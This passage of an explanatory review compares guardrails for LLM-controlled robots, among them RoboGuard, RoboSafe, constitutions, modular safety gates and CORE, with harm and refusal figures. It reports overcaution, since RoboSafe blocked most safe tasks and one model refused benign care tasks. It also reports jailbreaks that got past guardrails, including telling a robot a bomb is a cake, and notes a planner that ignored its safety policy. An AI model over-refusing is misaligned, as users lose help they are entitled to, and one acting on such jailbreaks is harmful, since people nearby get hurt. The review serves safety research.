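These figures need caution because Obi and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves and were presenting a rival system, SafeGate, which authorised none of the benchmark's unsafe commands. They also describe RoboGuard as checking commands against constraints written in advance, but its designers built it to check plans against constraints that it writes for each new map. Their more convincing point is that RoboGuard can only pass or fail a plan, so it has no good response when safety depends on a fact that is not on the map, whereas SafeGate can also ask the user for more information.

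Wang and colleagues' comparison carries more weight because they were not promoting their own guardrail. They attached six guardrails to the same simulated household robot and attacked it with the five jailbreaks described earlier. They also gave the robot 300 safe instructions to see how many each guardrail would block.

One of the six was RoboSafe, which takes nearly the opposite approach to RoboGuard. According to *RoboSafe* (2025), the system's vision-language model reads the user's instruction, looks at the scene and checks every action just before the robot performs it. It retrieves similar past cases from memory and writes short safety tests in Python, for example to check that the robot is not holding a knife. It also checks the order of recent actions. If the robot has turned on a stove and not turned it off within a set number of steps, RoboSafe inserts the missing action. Reading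 the instruction lets RoboSafe take the user's purpose into account, but it also exposes RoboSafe to jailbreak prompts.

The table shows four of the guardrails. Llama Guard 3 Vision is trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, and in this version it read only the instruction's text. MADRA has several LLMs debate whether an instruction is dangerous. The harm rates are averages over the five attacks.

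| Guardrail | Harm, GPT-4o planner | Harm, DeepSeek-V3.2 planner | Safe instructions blocked, DeepSeek-V3.2 planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
| RoboGuard | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| MADRA | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

RoboGuard roughly halved the harm, which is useful but far less than the reduction of more than 97% in its creators' tests. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Ravichandran and colleagues tested a robot that drives around and inspects things, with rules chosen for that job. Wang and colleagues' robot had 17 household skills, and the dangers in their tasks depend more on combinations of objects and actions than on where the robot goes. Even so, RoboGuard only partly met the first of its four requirements, which was to prevent harm across different settings.

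Wang and colleagues also report that 82% of the attacks bypassed RoboGuard with the GPT-4o planner, meaning that it never intervened in those episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the fall in harm, because intervening in only 18% of episodes could have reduced harm from 47.7% to about 30% at best, but harm fell to 23.9%. The researchers credit RoboGuard's ability to make the planner try again for the reduction, so they may have counted an episode as a bypass when RoboGuard rejected one plan and accepted a later one. The harm figures are therefore a better guide to how well RoboGuard worked.

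Llama Guard did slightly better than RoboGuard, although it had no information about the robot's surroundings. The benchmark favours a text-only approach, because its unsafe instructions usually describe something recognisably dangerous. A text classifier would have much less evidence if the instruction were harmless and the danger were in the room. But more context does not always improve a guardrail's decisions. Adding the robot's camera image raised the harm rate with Llama Guard from 20.1% to 28.6%, possibly because the pictures showed mostly ordinary household objects and made the request look safer.

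RoboSafe prevented the most harm but left the robot unable to complete most safe tasks. With GPT-4o as the planner, it blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks completed fell from 64.8% to 11.3%. The conference abstract of *RoboSafe* had claimed "near-original task performance". RoboSafe's memory was also built from part of the same collection of tasks that Wang and colleagues used, which may have helped it detect the unsafe ones. RoboGuard's 3.3% is good by comparison and supports the claim that the guardrail mostly leaves safe tasks alone.

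The evidence is mixed on whether RoboGuard is efficient enough to run while a robot is operating. Ravichandran and colleagues concluded that it was. They found that each check used one LLM call and about 4,300 tokens, the units in which LLMs process text, while an adaptive attack took 15 calls and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues measured time and found that RoboGuard added an average of 7.6 seconds to each safe task with the GPT-4o planner, while Llama Guard added less than one. Including replanning, tasks with RoboGuard took 2.8 times as long as with no guardrail when using GPT-4o, and about 15 times as long when using DeepSeek-V3.2. A slow rover on a twenty-minute inspection could probably tolerate a pause of several seconds, but a robot could not wait that long to react to someone stepping into its path.

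## Where a robot's safety should come from

A guardrail that takes several seconds to check a plan cannot be a robot's only protection, and Ravichandran and his co-authors do not want it to be. Robey and colleagues call for layered safeguards in their April 2026 *Science Robotics* paper, and Penn Engineering lists three layers. First, developers would write explicit rules, sometimes called a constitution, into a model's standing instructions. Second, they would put safety checks at several stages of the system, so that a single failure is less likely to compromise the whole robot. Third, they would train models on safety data to help them tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Ravichandran said that robots working around people need "comprehensive safeguards" that account for context and uncertainty.

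The argument for layering safeguards is that they fail in different ways. A clever prompt may get a model to break its written rules, but it cannot override a speed limit enforced by a motor controller. The controller, however, cannot distinguish a glass of water from a glass of bleach. Robey adds that older robots could often just shut down at preset limits, because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

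A list of safety layers leaves open which one should take priority when they conflict. For example, the model might classify reaching past someone's face as safe while a fixed limit forbids it. Researchers, including some who signed the paper, disagree about which should take priority.

### Rules in plain language

Google DeepMind has done the most detailed work on written rules. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) argue that people can read such rules, debate them and adapt them to a hospital or a factory, which they cannot do with a model's internal values. They doubted that anyone could think of enough rules unaided, so they took photographs of homes and offices and had AI models add a danger to each, such as a small child beside the robot, then write rules to prevent the accident. An LLM looked for cases where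 a rule gave the wrong answer and amended the rule. For example, Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version allows for minimising harm.

The researchers then measured how often a model agreed with people about which instructions were undesirable. With the best constitution, it agreed 87.7% of the time in normal use and 80.9% of the time when its prompt told it to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution. Their headline figure of 84.3% is the average of these two results. Without a constitution, the model agreed 83.6% and 33.6% of the time, respectively. The constitution therefore added only about four points in normal use and helped mainly when something had corrupted the model's values. Even that comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a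 vaguer question. The best constitution was almost 300,000 characters long, the length of a short book, although one of about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested their rules on the driving attacks from the 2024 jailbreaking study. They assumed that the attacker had already jailbroken the main model, and asked a second model whether the resulting command broke the constitution. The second model caught either five or all seven of the dangerous commands, depending on the constitution. It also caught all seven with no constitution when its prompt told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. In this test, having a second model mattered more than which rules it had. The test included no safe commands, so a checker that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

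Sermanet and colleagues left out the attacks on the wheeled robot and the robot dog because those involved only text. A user can tell a robot that the bomb on its back is a cake, and no rule will help unless the robot has a trustworthy way to check. They conclude that constitutions alone are not enough and propose putting them in a separate "safety brain" that screens every instruction before it reaches the robot's body. They did not build the full system. In a live demonstration, their model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of its rules protecting fragile items.

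### Limits outside the model

The central principle of *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is that a robot's safety modules should be separate from its foundation model. Foundation models are large, broadly trained models such as LLMs and VLMs. Kim and colleagues argue that a foundation model will sometimes fail however well developers train it, and that something outside it must then stop the robot. They want safety modules that no command can bypass. A "decision gate" reviews plans and can reject them or ask the user for clarification. An "action gate" works on motor commands and can slow, redirect or stop the robot.

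RoboGuard is a decision gate in these terms. Kim and colleagues object to relying on a decision gate alone because a sound plan can still go wrong during execution, for instance through unexpected contact. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a 2026 paper on voice-controlled exoskeleton arms, draws the same conclusion from earlier research on guardrails.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit of two gates with a household robot carrying a hot pan as a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot freeze while holding the pan. If the gates share information, the action gate can slow the robot down, keep it one metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and send it to a more distant counter.

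This is a thought experiment, and the paper reports no tests. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge a difficulty with their main principle. A decision gate has to understand meaning, so it will often contain its own foundation model, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. RoboGuard's main experiments used GPT-4o as both planner and guardrail.

The number of unsafe actions that get past a gate also depends on the planner. In tests in *LEASH* (2026), 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed an action gate when GPT-6 Luna was the planner, compared with 13 for Gemini 4 Argon, which sometimes ignored the safety policy. So it still matters to train the planner well, and current models vary. When *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six recent models on four unsafe instructions, four of the models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

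Barez, who co-wrote the *Science Robotics* paper, would take the final decision away from AI models. He wants safety layers "that don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. He cites the 2024 jailbreaks as evidence that a model's own safeguards can fail. The advantage is that nobody has to predict which prompt or misjudgement will cause the next failure. The zones require a sensor that can find people, but a laser scanner or depth camera can detect a body without interpreting the scene.

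Google DeepMind's latest robots have a stop function that resembles this brake, but it depends on the model detecting a person, which is the dependence Barez wants to avoid. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that the company's planning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halted a humanoid and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada says the company also uses traditional physical safety measures. According to OODA Loop, DeepMind's earlier AutoRT robots had a written constitution, an automatic stop triggered by excessive force on the joints, and a kill switch for human operators.

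Fixed limits are dependable but can't take context into account. A model that interprets the scene can, but it may be wrong. The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* says that existing methods already handle collisions and excessive force well, whichever model is in charge, while judging whether an action is right in context is a newer problem that came with foundation models. If so, Barez's limits are the safeguards closest to being ready, but they leave most of the newer problem unsolved. A no-entry zone would keep an arm away from someone's face, but it would not stop the robot from leaving a knife where a child could reach it.

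### CORE

Ravichandran's CORE, released in February 2026, combines the two approaches. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* describes how a VLM identifies what is dangerous and a fixed mathematical procedure keeps the robot away from it, so nobody has to give the robot a list of local hazards.

The VLM starts with general instructions about types of hazard. It then marks areas in the camera image as safe or unsafe using four terms: *on* a surface, *near* a solid object, *around* something that makes its surroundings dangerous, and *between* objects that form a barrier. It might mark the floor as safe but the area around a wet-floor sign as unsafe. If cones stand in a line across a corridor, it can mark the gaps between them as unsafe, whereas ordinary obstacle avoidance would let the robot drive through.

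Other software finds these areas in the image and transfers them to a grid of the ground, with cells 20 centimetres wide. Safe and unsafe readings accumulate in each cell as the robot moves. A cell with 12 safe readings and 18 unsafe ones gets a score of 12 / (12 + 18) = 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it is off limits. The drawback is that a cell with 16 safe readings and 14 unsafe ones stays open. If the VLM misses a hazard at first, the cell also stays open until the unsafe readings outnumber the earlier safe ones.

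The last step uses a control barrier function, which in CORE gives the robot's distance *h* to the edge of the safe area, with negative values outside it. *h* may not fall faster than 0.25*h* per second, so a robot one metre from the edge can approach at up to 0.25 metres per second, and a robot at the edge can go no further. The program chooses the command within this limit that is closest to the normal controller's command. A robot driving parallel to the edge therefore continues unchanged, while one approaching it too fast slows down or turns.

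The researchers ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the normal controller tried to take the robot somewhere inappropriate, such as past a line of cones, close to a working forklift or across a lawn. The other half were safe tasks that CORE should allow.

| Source of the safety rules | Unsafe tasks handled correctly | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
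| Correct rules for the site, supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
| CORE | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| General rules an LLM wrote in advance | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

Obstacle avoidance scored zero because the researchers chose situations in which it would not be enough. The 16.6% is more informative, but it comes from rules the LLM wrote without seeing the site. When the robot was given the correct rules in advance, it did at least as well as with CORE. A warehouse manager who can list every restricted area may not need CORE, whose advantage is in places nobody has described to the robot.

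On a real Spot robot dog in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 86.6% of 30 trials, with the same rate for safe and unsafe tasks. The failures there and in simulation happened because the VLM misinterpreted the scene or other software put a hazard in the wrong place. The barrier function caused none of them. In one simulated hospital trial, the VLM identified a rubbish bin and a table but missed a wet-floor sign in plain view. These results fit both sides of the argument, because the fixed barrier function was dependable but relied on the fallible VLM to identify what to avoid.

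CORE is also slow. Each VLM reading took 4.37 seconds on average, long enough for the robot to travel about a metre and a half at its top speed of 0.35 metres per second. The system discards measurements from within three metres, because close objects block the camera's view and make mistakes more likely. If someone stepped out of a doorway two metres ahead, the robot would probably need a separate, faster safeguard to avoid them.

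The researchers calculate that the robot will complete at least 90% of journeys safely. This guarantee assumes that the VLM gets three chances to detect a hazard from four metres away, with about a 75% chance of success each time. For three chances, each reading must take about three seconds. At the measured speed there is time for only two readings, which would raise the chance of missing the hazard every time from about 2% to 6%.

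A bigger concern is the assumption that the 75% holds in every setting. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is not conservative, and that the guarantee would fall to 75% if the VLM failed completely in a quarter of settings. They cite the 93.3% success rate as support for the guarantee, but 28 successes in 30 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 78% to 99%.

They also didn't test any jailbreaks. Like RoboGuard's LLM, CORE's VLM doesn't receive the user's request, but an attacker might still mislead it with a false sign or by moving some cones. CORE controls only where the robot goes. Secretly watching people was one of the harmful tasks in the 2024 study, and a robot could do that from a permitted corridor without breaking any of CORE's constraints.

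### The cost of caution

Some of the most useful things a robot could do involve touching people, sometimes with force. In *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, Xie, Rice and Correll (2025) of the University of Colorado Boulder tested how safeguards affect such tasks. They asked three VLMs to plan the forces a robot arm should apply in three helpful tasks and three harmful ones. The helpful tasks were setting a dislocated wrist, massaging a neck and making a surgical incision. The harmful ones used similar movements to break a wrist, strangle someone and stab someone. In half of the 1,800 queries, the researchers added Asimov's rule against injuring people and told the model to stop if it might be breaking that rule.

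The share of harmful requests that produced a forceful plan fell from 53% to 19%, but the share of helpful ones also fell, from 50% to about 38%. In a second experiment, on how firmly a robot should grip, harmful responses fell from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%. Some of the helpful requests in that experiment, such as checking a swollen wrist for a fracture, needed only a light touch.

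The safeguard's effect on helpful plans varied widely between models. In the force-planning experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini's harmful plans fell from 84% to 27%, while its helpful ones fell only from 75% to 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped producing harmful plans entirely, but its helpful ones fell from 31% to 18%, and in the grip experiment it stopped helping altogether. A safeguard can therefore prevent many harmful plans without blocking many helpful ones, at least with some models. All three models tested are now old, no robot carried out the plans, and the researchers counted a plan as helpful if it used enough force, without checking whether it would have worked. They also chose a simple safeguard, so a more carefully written rule might block fewer helpful plans.

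Xie and colleagues argue that care robots will have to learn the boundary between help and harm, and sometimes act close to it. That is hard to reconcile with Barez's no-entry zones. A robot whose arms cannot come near a person cannot massage a neck or help someone out of bed, yet Barez expects robots to assist the elderly. An engineer could instead let the robot enter the zone for approved tasks and limit its force. But then something has to determine whether the current task is approved, and if a model does this, the safeguard again depends on the AI being right.

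### Who is liable

Barez also asks who should take the blame when a robot injures someone: the user who gave the command, the company that built the hardware or the one that trained the model. He wrote in June 2026 that laws in the UK, the US and the EU appeared unprepared. Product liability, warranty and consumer protection laws seem to apply, but they remain untested in such cases. He expects commercial pressure to favour fast deployment over careful safety engineering until regulators assign liability.

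The EU has answered part of the question in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can bring a claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the manufacturer of the whole product. A company cannot reduce its liability to that person by showing that someone else's actions contributed to the harm, which could matter after a jailbreak. But the injured person generally still has to prove that the product was defective, and courts have yet to decide whether a robot is defective because a user can talk it into causing harm.

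The choice of safeguards could affect how easily anyone can determine who is responsible when a robot causes harm. Investigators can test whether an emergency brake worked, but if a model misread a room, the robot's maker and the model's developer could each blame the other. Kim and colleagues want safety modules that outsiders can audit separately from the model, which would at least help show which part failed.
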